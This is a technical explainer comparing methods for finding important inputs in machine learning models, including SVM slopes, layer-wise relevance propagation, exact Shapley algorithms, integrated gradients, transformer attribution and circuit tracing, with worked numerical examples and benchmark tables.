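An accurate model can also have an unstable map. In the poster's second experiment, eight people tapped their left or right fingers. An SVM identified the hand from the scans with 99.1% accuracy, and a related model, the relevance vector machine, did so with 98.0%. But maps from different parts of the data had a reproducibility score of 0.86 for the SVM and only 0.44 for the relevance vector machine. This difference may be because the SVM kept 64 of its 80 training examples on average, while the relevance vector machine kept only three.

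### Where the slope misleads

Slopes work poorly when γ is large. Suppose that an SVM has one support vector per class, (1,0) for class +1 and (−1,0) for class −1, with equal weights of 1, no offset and γ = 3. Its score is

f(x) = exp(−3[(x₁ − 1)² + x₂²]) − exp(−3[(x₁ + 1)² + x₂²])

This is positive when x is closer to (1,0) than to (−1,0), that is, when x₁ is positive, so the class depends only on input 1.

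At (1,0) the score is 1.00 and the class is clear, but the slope is 0.00007 in input 1 and 0 in input 2, as if neither input mattered. This point is a support vector, and a support vector adds nothing to the slope at its own position because the gap xⱼ − xᵢⱼ is zero there. The other support vector is too far away to have much effect.

Other cases give worse answers. At (1.5,0), the slope in input 1 is −1.42, so input 1 seems to count against class +1, even though the case is now farther from the boundary. At (1,0.5), the slope is almost zero in input 1 and −1.42 in input 2, which has no influence on the class.

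All these slopes are correct for f. The score forms a hill around each positive support vector and a hollow around each negative one, and moving off a hilltop in any direction lowers the score. But the way down may not lead towards the boundary between the classes. With a smaller γ, the hills are wide and overlap. At γ = 0.1, the slope in input 1 at (1,0) is 0.27, well above zero.

Sensitivity maps can have the same problem, because they average slopes over the training cases, many of which may be support vectors. Johnson and colleagues multiply each SVM slope by 1 − tanh²(f), where f is the score. This factor is 1 on the boundary and shrinks as the score moves away from zero, so cases near the boundary have more influence. But at (1, 0.5) the factor is still 0.81, so input 2 would still look important there.

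### Rewriting the SVM as a network

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, replace f with another score that always gives the same class. Let S₊ be the case's total similarity to the positive support vectors, each multiplied by its weight α, and let S₋ be the same total for the negative ones. If there is no offset, the SVM's score is S₊ − S₋. The new score works out to

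g(x) = (1/γ) log(S₊/S₋)

Both scores are positive exactly when S₊ is larger than S₋. In the example with two support vectors, the logarithm undoes the exponentials and leaves g(x) = 4x₁, which has no hill or hollow and does not depend on input 2.

With many support vectors, g is not linear. Bley and colleagues write it as a neural network with three layers:

1. The first layer has one unit for every pair of a positive support vector p and a negative one n. The unit computes the linear score z = 2(p − n)·(x − m) + (1/γ) log(αₚ/αₙ), where m is the midpoint between p and n. If the two weights are equal, z is positive when x is closer to p than to n.
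2. For each n, the second layer takes a smooth maximum of z over all the positive support vectors, h = (1/γ) log Σ exp(γz). This is close to the largest z when γ is large.
3. The third layer takes a smooth minimum of h over all the negative support vectors, g = −(1/γ) log Σ exp(−γh).

Roughly, the network assigns a case to class +1 if, for every negative support vector, some positive one is closer to the case. If the SVM has an offset, the offset becomes an extra support vector at the position of the case itself. Rewriting the SVM as this network requires no new training.

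Bley and colleagues then apply layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from neural networks that passes a prediction backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs. First they divide g among the pairs. With their recommended settings, a pair's share is p's fraction of S₊ multiplied by n's fraction of S₋, so the support vectors most similar to the case dominate. Next they divide each pair's part among the inputs. Input j receives

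share × 2(pⱼ − nⱼ) × (xⱼ − ηmⱼ)

An input gets credit from a pair only if its value differs between p and n. The setting η, between 0 and 1, determines the point from which the method measures the case. At η = 0 this point is the origin, which is the average case in standardised data, and the method amounts to gradient times input applied to g. At η = 1 it is the midpoint of the pair, which lies on or near the local boundary. Bley and colleagues recommend η = 0 for γ up to 0.1, rising to η = 1 at about γ = 32, for data scaled so the median distance between two cases is 1. The credits may not add up exactly to g, because the method treats the shares as constants although they change with x.

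The example has only one pair, so its share is 1. The weights 2(p − n) are (4,0) and the midpoint is (0,0). At (1,0) the rewritten score is 4, all of which is attributed to input 1.

An SVM with 1,000 support vectors in each class has a million pairs, but the sum over pairs splits into one sum for each class, so an explanation takes about as much computation as two predictions.

### How well the rewriting works

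Bley and colleagues trained Gaussian-kernel SVMs on 11 datasets and ran a removal test on 300 cases from each. They replaced the deleted inputs with values that fitted the remaining ones. After each deletion they recorded +1 if the SVM still chose the original class and −1 if it had switched. The average lies between −1 and 1, and a lower number means that the method found the decisive inputs sooner. LRP came first on six datasets, second on two and third on three. Six of the 11 give a fair picture:

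| Dataset | γ | Squared slope | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Shapley (sampled) | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST (images) | 3 | 0.704 | 0.222 | 0.338 | 0.185 | 0.345 | 0.040 |
| PneumoniaMNIST (images) | 3 | 0.884 | 0.589 | 0.586 | 0.494 | 0.587 | 0.354 |
| Wine quality | 10 | 0.559 | 0.460 | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.326 | 0.277 |
| Car evaluation | 3 | 0.305 | 0.203 | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.023 | 0.058 |
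| Rice varieties | 1 | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.686 | 0.709 | 0.696 |
| Breast cancer | 0.01 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.503 |

Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a path from a baseline to the case. On the breast cancer data, γ is so small that the SVM is nearly linear, so all the methods except the squared slope agree, as expected. LRP gained most on strongly curved models, particularly for images, where deleting a single pixel, as occlusion does, reveals little.

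The squared slope came last on nine of the 11 datasets, partly because it ignores direction. Methods score well on the test when they find the inputs that support the predicted class, but the squared slope ranks inputs that oppose that class just as high.

The comparison was easier for LRP than it appears from the table. The Shapley values came from only 10 random orders of the inputs, and integrated gradients from only 10 steps along the path. Both would probably do better with more computing. The results therefore show that LRP is accurate for how little computing it needs, but not whether it would beat exact Shapley values. LRP did beat occlusion, which involves no sampling, on nine datasets. The test also counts only changes of class, which favours LRP because it was designed to explain the class rather than the size of f.

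Bley and colleagues also tested which parts of their method help. Applying plain gradient times input to g instead of f improved the result on every dataset, and the LRP rules improved it further. Removing the hills and hollows is therefore useful even without the LRP rules.

Bley and colleagues used LRP to explain SVMs that predict how blind tasters rated Portuguese white wines from chemical measurements. An earlier study of the same data had ranked the measurements by their influence on an SVM but had not shown whether each one raised or lowered the predicted quality. With a very small γ, LRP gave nearly straight-line relationships. With γ = 0.2, the effect of sugar depended on chloride, a component of salt. A medium amount of sugar gave the highest predicted quality in wines with little chloride, but more sugar steadily lowered it in wines with a lot of chloride. Bley and colleagues suggest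 that sugar may make salty wines taste saltier. Similarly, acidity raised the predicted quality of sweet wines and lowered that of dry ones.

No single weight for sugar could express this pattern. However, the pattern is in the SVM's predictions, and the tasters did not rate any wine again after sugar or salt was added, so another property that varies with both could be responsible.

The method also works for kernel machines that predict a number. Bley and colleagues trained several to predict how unevenly electric charge is distributed in a molecule, using two common ways of describing its shape. Models given plain distances between atoms relied mostly on the long distances. Models given a description in which close, heavy atoms produce large values relied on short distances between atoms other than hydrogen. Their errors were not very different (0.465 and 0.513 debye for one group of molecules),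 so the choice of description affected what the models relied on more than how well they predicted.

### Exact Shapley values

Shapley values do not use slopes, so they still work at a peak of the function, where the slope is zero. They are hard to compute because there are so many subsets of inputs to consider. Mohammadi and colleagues' method, PKeX-Shapley, avoids going through every subset by using the fact that the Gaussian kernel is a product of one kernel per input, k₁k₂…k_d.

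Consider a single support vector. A missing input has a factor of 1, so adding input 1 to a set of present inputs changes the similarity by (k₁ − 1) times the product of the factors already there. The term (k₁ − 1) is the same for every set and can be taken out of the sum. With three inputs, the support vector contributes its signed weight times the following to the Shapley value of input 1:

(k₁ − 1) × [1/3 + (k₂ + k₃)/6 + k₂k₃/3]

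For each size of set, the bracket needs only the sum of all products of that many factors. These sums are the coefficients of a polynomial:

(1 + k₂s)(1 + k₃s) = 1 + (k₂ + k₃)s + k₂k₃s²

With 50 inputs, the bracket would contain 2⁴⁹ products, over 500 trillion. But one can multiply out the polynomial one factor at a time and keep only its 50 coefficients. Mohammadi and colleagues also reuse intermediate results from one input to the next, so running time grows only as d².

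A faster version appeared in 2026. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, write the same bracket as an integral:

∫₀¹ (1 − t + tk₂)(1 − t + tk₃) dt

This corresponds to including each of the other inputs with probability t and averaging over all values of t. Evaluating the product at d/2 values of t gives the exact answer, and usually far fewer are enough. The method calculates in advance how many it needs for a chosen accuracy. For Gaussian-kernel models, five or six values guaranteed an error of at most one millionth in every Shapley value. The median times for explaining one prediction on the same processor were:

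| Inputs | PKeX-Shapley | QuadraSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 s | 0.002 s |
| 500 | 17.5 s | 0.038 s |
| 1,000 | 79.4 s | 0.055 s |
| 5,000 | over 300 s | 0.30 s |

QuadraSHAP also computed Shapley values for SVMs that classify texts by 5,000 word features, taking 1.5 to 24 seconds per text. The number of inputs is therefore no longer a serious obstacle to computing Shapley values for these models.

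The meaning of the values depends on how a missing input is defined. If a missing input gets a factor of 1, removing age treats a patient as having the same age as every support vector at once, even if one was 30 and another 80. The advantage is that the user doesn't have to choose a baseline or supply other data. Since a Gaussian factor is never above 1, including an input can only lower similarities, so an input supports class +1 by making the case less similar to the negative support vectors.

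In the example with two support vectors, the methods give these credits to inputs 1 and 2:

| Case | Score f | Slopes of f | Shapley values | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 4, 0 |
| (1.5,0) | 0.47 | −1.42, 0.00 | 0.47, 0.00 | 6, 0 |
| (1,0.5) | 0.47 | 0.00, −1.42 | 0.74, −0.26 | 4, 0 |

Shapley values and LRP both identify input 1 where the slopes fail, but they differ on input 2 in the last row. Moving from (1,0) to (1,0.5) lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.47, and Shapley values assign some of that drop to input 2. LRP assigns nothing to input 2 because the class does not depend on it. Someone who uses only the SVM's class will prefer the LRP result, but anyone who treats a high score as a sign of confidence needs to know that input 2 affects the score.

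### Averaging over missing inputs

*RKHS-SHAP* (Chau, Hu and colleagues, 2021) had earlier adapted Shapley values to kernel machines with a more usual definition of a missing input. It averages the prediction over the values that the missing inputs take in the data. Normally this means running the model on many artificial cases, each combining the present inputs of one case with the missing inputs of another. With a kernel machine, one can avoid these runs by replacing the factors of the missing inputs, for each support vector, with the average of their product over the training data.

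This version ignores any relationship between the missing and the present inputs. Chau and colleagues offer a second version that accounts for it by giving more weight to training cases that resemble the patient on the present inputs. For example, if age is missing and the patient has high blood pressure, the ages of people with high blood pressure count more in the average. As with other models, averaging this way can give credit to an input that the model does not use.

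In tests, the first version was exactly as accurate as Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, because the two are mathematically equivalent, but it was much faster. Chau and colleagues also prove that two nearly identical cases cannot get very different explanations if the learned function has a small norm, a measure of its complexity. This guarantee weakens as γ grows.

RKHS-SHAP needs less computation for each subset but does not reduce the number of subsets, so with many inputs it has to sample them. Mohammadi and colleagues measured how much error sampling can introduce, using their own definition of a missing input. With 10 inputs, a sample of 200 subsets gave nearly perfect results. With 50 inputs, the relative errors of the 50 values added up to more than 9 with 200 subsets, more than 1 with 10,000 and about 0.05 with 100,000.

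They also compared the methods on simulated data with 50 inputs, of which 17 affected the target. PKeX-Shapley found at least as many of the 17 as RKHS-SHAP and the other sampling methods. It took about two seconds per case, while the sampling methods took around 30 seconds with 500 subsets. The differences in accuracy may come from how the methods define a missing input as well as from sampling.

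QuadraSHAP can also average over a chosen set of background cases without sampling subsets, so users no longer have to choose between exact values and averaging over data. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of background cases. Averaging is better for someone who wants to know how a patient differs from typical patients, because the neutral factor of 1 does not represent a typical patient.

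### Kernels with one width per input

All these methods explain an SVM after training. An alternative is to give the kernel a separate γ for each input:

k(x, x′) = exp(−Σ γⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²)

If training sets γⱼ to zero, the model ignores input j. Learning a separate γⱼ for each input is called automatic relevance determination. It is common in Gaussian processes, which are kernel models that also estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. The kernel is still a product of one factor per input, so the exact Shapley methods still apply.

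Chau and colleagues object to reading the learned γ values as measures of importance. They argue that the values give only a global ranking, which may not hold for a particular patient, and that a value for a yes-or-no input is hard to compare with one for a continuous input. They add that users often choose the widths from a list of candidates, so the ranking partly depends on the list. Trying every combination also soon becomes impossible, since five candidates for each of ten inputs make almost ten million combinations.

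A more basic problem is that a large γⱼ lets the score bend sharply along input j but doesn't mean that the input has a large effect. Suppose a patient's risk rises steeply in a straight line with age, and rises and falls slightly but repeatedly with some blood measurement. A good fit needs only a small γ for age but a large one for the blood measurement, so ranking inputs by γ would put the less important one first. Separate widths also can't identify a combination of inputs, such as the difference between two measurements, although some newer kernels learn such combinations.

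Other researchers have changed the kernel or its penalty to make the trained model easier to interpret. *Interpretable Kernels* (2025) rewrites the penalty on complicated functions so that the model can be interpreted approximately as a linear function of the original inputs, and reports what proportion of the penalty the approximation accounts for. If this proportion is low, the linear interpretation leaves out much of the model.

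Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas (2026), in *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels*, use kernels built from orthogonal polynomials with a finite feature space. This lets them divide the squared length of the SVM's weight vector exactly among single inputs and interactions. They point out that of two SVMs with similar accuracy, one may rely mainly on separate inputs and the other on their interactions. The shares describe the model as a whole and, because they come from squared weights, do not show whether an input raises or lowers the score.

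## How are the important inputs of a neural network found?

In a neural network, weights connect each input to hidden units, so an input's effect on the prediction depends on the later layers as well as on its own weights. The earliest methods multiplied the weights along each path from an input to the output. Later methods use the slope of the output with respect to each input, or pass the prediction back through the layers and divide it among the inputs.

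### Multiplying weights along paths

In a network with one hidden layer, let wᵢⱼ be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ the weight from that unit to the output. The product wᵢⱼvⱼ is then the strength of one path. Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020), in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, write out the two best-known ways of combining these products. Olden's connection weights add them up with their signs:

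Oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ

Garson's algorithm, from 1991, calculates each input's share of the total |wᵢⱼvⱼ| for each hidden unit. It then adds up each input's shares over all the hidden units.

The absolute values can hide effects that cancel. Consider a small network with inputs a and b and two ReLU units:

f = max(0, 2a + b) − max(0, 2a − b)

| Input | Path through unit 1 | Path through unit 2 | Olden | Garson (share) |
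|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × (−1) = −2 | 0 | 67% |
| b | 1 × 1 = 1 | (−1) × (−1) = 1 | 2 | 33% |

When both units are active, the output is (2a + b) − (2a − b) = 2b, so a has no effect. Olden's method gives the right answer, but Garson's algorithm ranks a first because it counts two paths that cancel as two strong paths.

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, compared the methods common in ecology on simulated data, where they knew the true importance of each input. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's algorithm did worst, although ecologists used it more than any other. Chemists have since used it too, for example to rank two electric currents in *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous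 quantification of nitrophenols*. According to the documentation of an R package on CRAN, Garson's algorithm works only for networks with one hidden layer and one output, while Olden's connection weights method can handle more of both.

The same small network also shows a weakness in Olden's method. At a = 0.2 and b = 1, the second unit receives 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 and outputs 0. The prediction is now 2a + b = 1.4, and a has twice as much effect per unit as b. Olden's score for a is still 0, because the weights have not changed. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) points out that both methods use only the weights and ignore the activation functions (here ReLU) and the input values.

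### Slopes and saturation

The slope of the prediction with respect to each input, also called the gradient, takes all of these into account. At (1,1) the slopes of the small network are 0 for a and 2 for b, and at (0.2,1) they are 2 and 1. Back-propagation, the procedure used in training, also gives these slopes if it continues back to the inputs.

Pizarroso and colleagues average these slopes over a dataset to get a global measure. They recommend normalising the inputs first, since slopes depend on units just as weights do. They also argue that if a network predicts accurately enough, its slopes will be the same whatever its structure and training. This seems too strong, because two curves can pass very close to the same points and still have different slopes there.

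Slopes show how a prediction would vary if the inputs changed, whereas people usually want to know which inputs led to the prediction. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) makes this distinction. For a photograph of a car, the slopes show which pixels would make the image more or less car-like if they changed, but not necessarily which pixels made the network recognise a car.

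Gradient times input comes closer to answering the second question by multiplying each slope by the input's value. In the small network, it gives 0 and 2 at (1,1), which add up to the prediction of 2, and 0.4 and 1 at (0.2,1), which add up to the prediction of 1.4. The sums equal the predictions because none of the units has an offset.

With offsets, the method can fail completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input:

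f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

In this example, the network's only input is x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though x raised the output from 0 to 1. This is called saturation. Something similar happens when a classifier already assigns a class a probability of 99.9%. More evidence hardly changes the probability, so the slopes can be tiny even for the inputs that determined the classification.

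### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to measure the slope along the whole way from a baseline x′ to the case x, rather than only at x. Integrated gradients are defined as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The integral is the average slope in input i along the straight line from x′ to x. In the saturation example, the output has slope 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and slope 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

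The credits always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by averaging the slope at evenly spaced points. The example gives 0.90 with 20 points and 0.98 with 100. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Because the correct total is known, a user can check the sum and add points if it is too far off.

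Integrated gradients often treat interactions as the Shapley value does, but not always. For f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), both methods give 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1,3) with the same baseline, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline to (1,3). The Shapley value gives each input ½, because neither alone can raise the minimum above 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. They also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others found counterexamples to the first uniqueness claims, and it proves new versions.

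The choice of baseline matters more in practice. In the saturation example at x = 2, a baseline of 0 gives x a credit of 1, a baseline of 0.5 gives 0.5, and any baseline of 1 or more gives 0. Changing the baseline can also reverse the ranking of two inputs, as it can for occlusion and the Shapley value.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. For text, they use all-zero embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words). With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0 for every black pixel, so those pixels get no credit even if the network recognised a crow by its colour. In medical records, zero is rarely neutral. A living patient cannot have a blood pressure of zero, for example, so an average patient makes more sense as a baseline.

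Even so, the method has exposed faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, and several atoms in one molecule got identical credit despite being bonded to different atoms. The reason was that the network's design did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the method showed that the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question.

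### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs no baseline. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the prediction and hand it back one layer at a time. Each unit passes on its share, called its relevance, to the units below it in proportion to what they contributed. If zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to unit j plus its offset, the rule is

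Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

In the small network at (1,1), the hidden units output 3 and 1, and the prediction is 3 − 1 = 2. LRP then proceeds as follows:

1. The output has relevance 2. Unit 1 contributed 3 of the total of 2, so it gets 3/2 × 2 = 3. Unit 2 contributed −1, so it gets −1/2 × 2 = −1.
2. Unit 1's total of 3 consists of 2 from a and 1 from b. Its relevance of 3 therefore gives 2 to a and 1 to b.
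3. Unit 2's total of 1 consists of 2 from a and −1 from b. Its relevance of −1 gives 2/1 × (−1) = −2 to a and −1/1 × (−1) = 1 to b.
4. Adding these up, a gets 2 − 2 = 0 and b gets 1 + 1 = 2.

The relevance adds up to 2 in every layer. This conservation property holds exactly only without offsets. If unit 1 had an offset of 1, the prediction would be 3, but the inputs would still get 0 and 2, and the offset would get the remaining 1.

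When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the ratios become very large. Contributions of 5 and −4.9 add up to 0.1, which gives ratios of 50 and −49. The stabilised rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

With ε = 0.1, the ratios fall to 25 and −24.5. They add up to 0.5 instead of 1, so half of this unit's relevance is lost. Usually ε is small compared with zⱼ, so the loss is minor.

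An explanation can satisfy conservation and still be poor. Montavon and colleagues note that the total would still be right if the prediction were divided equally among all pixels or given entirely to the first one. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and the choice of rule can change the ranking. One variant passes relevance only along positive contributions. In the small network, unit 1 then gets the full relevance of 2 and passes 1.33 to a and 0.67 to b. This rule leaves out the path that cancels a's effect, so a ranks first, as it did with Garson's algorithm for much the same reason.

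Nonetheless, such rules are popular for images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes a milder version that amplifies positive contributions. It reports that using different rules in different layers gives more faithful maps than any single rule, but warns that under some rules, an input the network does not use can receive relevance.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) showed in *Not Just a Black Box* that the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input for ReLU networks if zⱼ includes the offsets and ε is negligible. In the small network, for example, both methods give 0 and 2. LRP therefore also fails on the saturation example. At x = 2 the ReLU unit outputs 0, so LRP assigns the whole prediction to the offset of 1 and none of it to x. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) found the same resemblance in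 ReLU networks trained on a simple model of chaotic motion, and noted that LRP there shares the implicit zero baseline of gradient times input.

Sundararajan and colleagues had credited LRP with avoiding the problem of flat regions, which is right for some other networks. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that LRP's stabilised rule equals gradient times input, except that it replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. An older activation function, tanh, flattens out gradually towards 1. For an input of 2, its output is 0.96, its slope is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.48, so gradient times input gives 0.14, while LRP gives the full 0.96. For an active ReLU unit, the slope and the ratio are both 1, so the replacement changes nothing.

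Bach and colleagues tried LRP on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.25% accuracy. LRP can show which parts of an image count for or against any class, including one that the network rejected. For an image of a 2, the lower part of the digit counted in favour of both "2" and "6". The arc at the top counted strongly against "6", which explains why the network did not choose it.

In *Machine learning to predict early TNF inhibitor users*, Lee, Eun and colleagues (2020) trained a network with five hidden layers to predict which of 595 patients with a form of spinal arthritis would soon need a stronger drug. A backward method called "risk backpropagation" ranked two blood markers of inflammation, CRP and ESR, highest among the 14 inputs. Two models built from decision trees also ranked these two highest, but the order of the other inputs varied between models. The average levels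 of both markers differed clearly between the two groups of patients, so their high ranking is credible but not surprising.

### What the methods cost

LRP and gradients take little computation because they work backward through the network one layer at a time. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units, 100¹⁰ paths lead from each input to the output, too many to follow one by one. But a unit's relevance already sums up the effect of all the paths from that unit to the output, so the backward pass uses only that number from each unit to compute the relevance of the layer below. It uses each weight once, and there are only about 90,000 weights between the hidden layers. Explaining a prediction takes one forward and one backward pass, however many inputs there are.

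Shapley values don't benefit from the layers this way. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an image of 100 × 100 pixels. A single random order of the 10,000 pixels requires about 10,000 runs of the network, with one pixel added each time.

| Method | Work for 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input, LRP | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
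| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 10,001 forward passes |
| Shapley values from 10 random orders | about 100,000 forward passes |
| Exact Shapley values from the definition | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forward passes |

Grouping pixels into patches reduces the computation needed for occlusion and Shapley values. The shortcut for computing exact Shapley values for Gaussian-kernel SVMs does not work for ordinary networks, because they are not products with one factor per input. Shapley values also require the network's output for images with many pixels missing, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that these unfamiliar images distort the results. Integrated gradients also use unusual images, but a darkened photograph is less strange than one with half of its pixels deleted at random.

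### Attribution in transformers

Large language models are transformers, which have parts that the basic LRP rule does not cover. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token with a weighted sum of information from other tokens. The network calculates these attention weights from the tokens themselves. A small ordinary network, the MLP block, then processes each token separately. Normalisation between these steps keeps the numbers on a common scale.

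Attention multiplies the attention weight by the information it brings in, and both depend on the text. As with the interaction 2x₁x₂, gradient times input counts the full product once for each factor. The first LRP rules for transformers treat the attention weights as constants, so they assign the whole product to the information. AttnLRP, a 2024 variant, assigns half to each factor and also traces the attention weights back to the tokens.

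Normalisation causes a different problem. Take the simplified step f = x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²) at (3,4), where the output is 3/5 = 0.6. Gradient times input gives 0.384 to x₁ and −0.384 to x₂. These scores always sum to zero because scaling both inputs equally leaves the output unchanged. LRP treats the denominator as a constant 5, which gives 0.6 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. This restores conservation but ignores the effect of x₂ on the denominator.

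Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compared these methods on a grammar task. In a phrase such as "the letters in the drawer", the plural subject "letters" calls for "are" rather than "is". For about 29,000 examples, they explained the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms and checked whether the subject was among the two tokens with the most credit. The comparison assumes that a model which picks the right verb does so because of the subject. These are the proportions of successes on three of the six models:

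| Method | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (small) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| LRP with constant attention | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Size of the slope | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random credit | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit also divides up the prediction, but it does not trace the MLP blocks' contributions back to the tokens. It did best on GPT-2, while AttnLRP did best on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the models have mostly similar components. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another. Gradient times input, which equals basic LRP in a plain ReLU network, did about as well as chance on GPT-2 and not much better on Llama.

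LRP still takes little computation in transformers. Arras and colleagues showed that it can be computed by stopping gradients from flowing through the parts that LRP treats as constant, running ordinary back-propagation, and multiplying the result by the inputs. For AttnLRP, this was about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as earlier software. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead runs LRP on the record of operations that standard software already keeps for calculating gradients, and aims to make it work on any network.

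### Tracing learned features in language models

Knowing which tokens mattered often explains little about how a language model produced its answer. Suppose a model correctly completes "The currency of the country whose capital is Oslo is the" with "krone". Attribution would probably highlight "currency" and "Oslo", but it would not show whether the model first identified the country as Norway or had memorised a direct link between Oslo and krone. To find out, researchers look for learned features, the quantities that the model computes between its input and its answer.

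Single units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set, then reconstructs the activity from them. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A transcoder also uses a few active features, but it imitates an MLP block by predicting the block's output from its input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders for this reason to study a model that handles both images and text.

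*Circuit Tracing*, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic published in 2025, links such features together. It replaces the MLP blocks of a language model with a transcoder and draws an attribution graph for one prompt. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens. Each edge shows how much one node directly affects another:

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

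If a "Norway" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "krone" feature is 0.5, the edge between them has a strength of 2. The weights between features are fixed for a given prompt because the method, like LRP, treats the attention weights and normalisation as constants. An edge's strength is in effect gradient times input, applied to learned features instead of tokens.

Transcoders do not imitate the MLP blocks perfectly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to add an error term at each block equal to the block's real output minus the transcoder's. The replacement model then gives exactly the same answer as the original, but only on the prompt used to compute the error terms. These terms have no known meaning, so the graph explains less when more influence passes through them.

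*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measured how much of the influence in attribution graphs passes through features rather than error terms. The study trained transcoders whose layers share 360 active features per token, so that layers with more to represent can use more of them. It then scored attribution graphs for 100 prompts in two ways. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input tokens to the output through features alone. It was 0.617, compared with 0.577 when every layer had a fixed quota of features. The completeness score, which is more lenient, measures how much of each node's incoming influence comes from features and tokens rather than error terms, giving more weight to nodes that matter more for the output. It was 0.902, compared with 0.894 with fixed quotas.

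So even with the best of these transcoders, about 38% of the influence passed through at least one error term on its way to the output. The difference between the two scores makes sense, because a path with several steps counts as explained only if every step is. The evaluation was limited to 100 prompts because each one requires tracing every active feature at every token. Anthropic is also cautious in summarizing its work on the model Claude, writing that the method "sheds light on a part of what happens" when Claude responds.

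Reading the graphs also takes human work. Graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* include up to 7,500 features, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* relied on experts to reduce each graph to a readable circuit. Even a graph with no error terms would leave out part of the computation, because it takes the attention weights as given. It could show that information about Oslo reached the end of the sentence and activated "krone", but not why the model attended to Oslo.

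## How can one tell whether an importance ranking is correct?

Attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction, so people need a way to check their rankings. The first step is to decide whether a ranking should describe which inputs the model responds to or which inputs are related to the target, the real-world quantity that the model predicts. People often confuse the two, but a ranking can be right about the model and wrong about the target.

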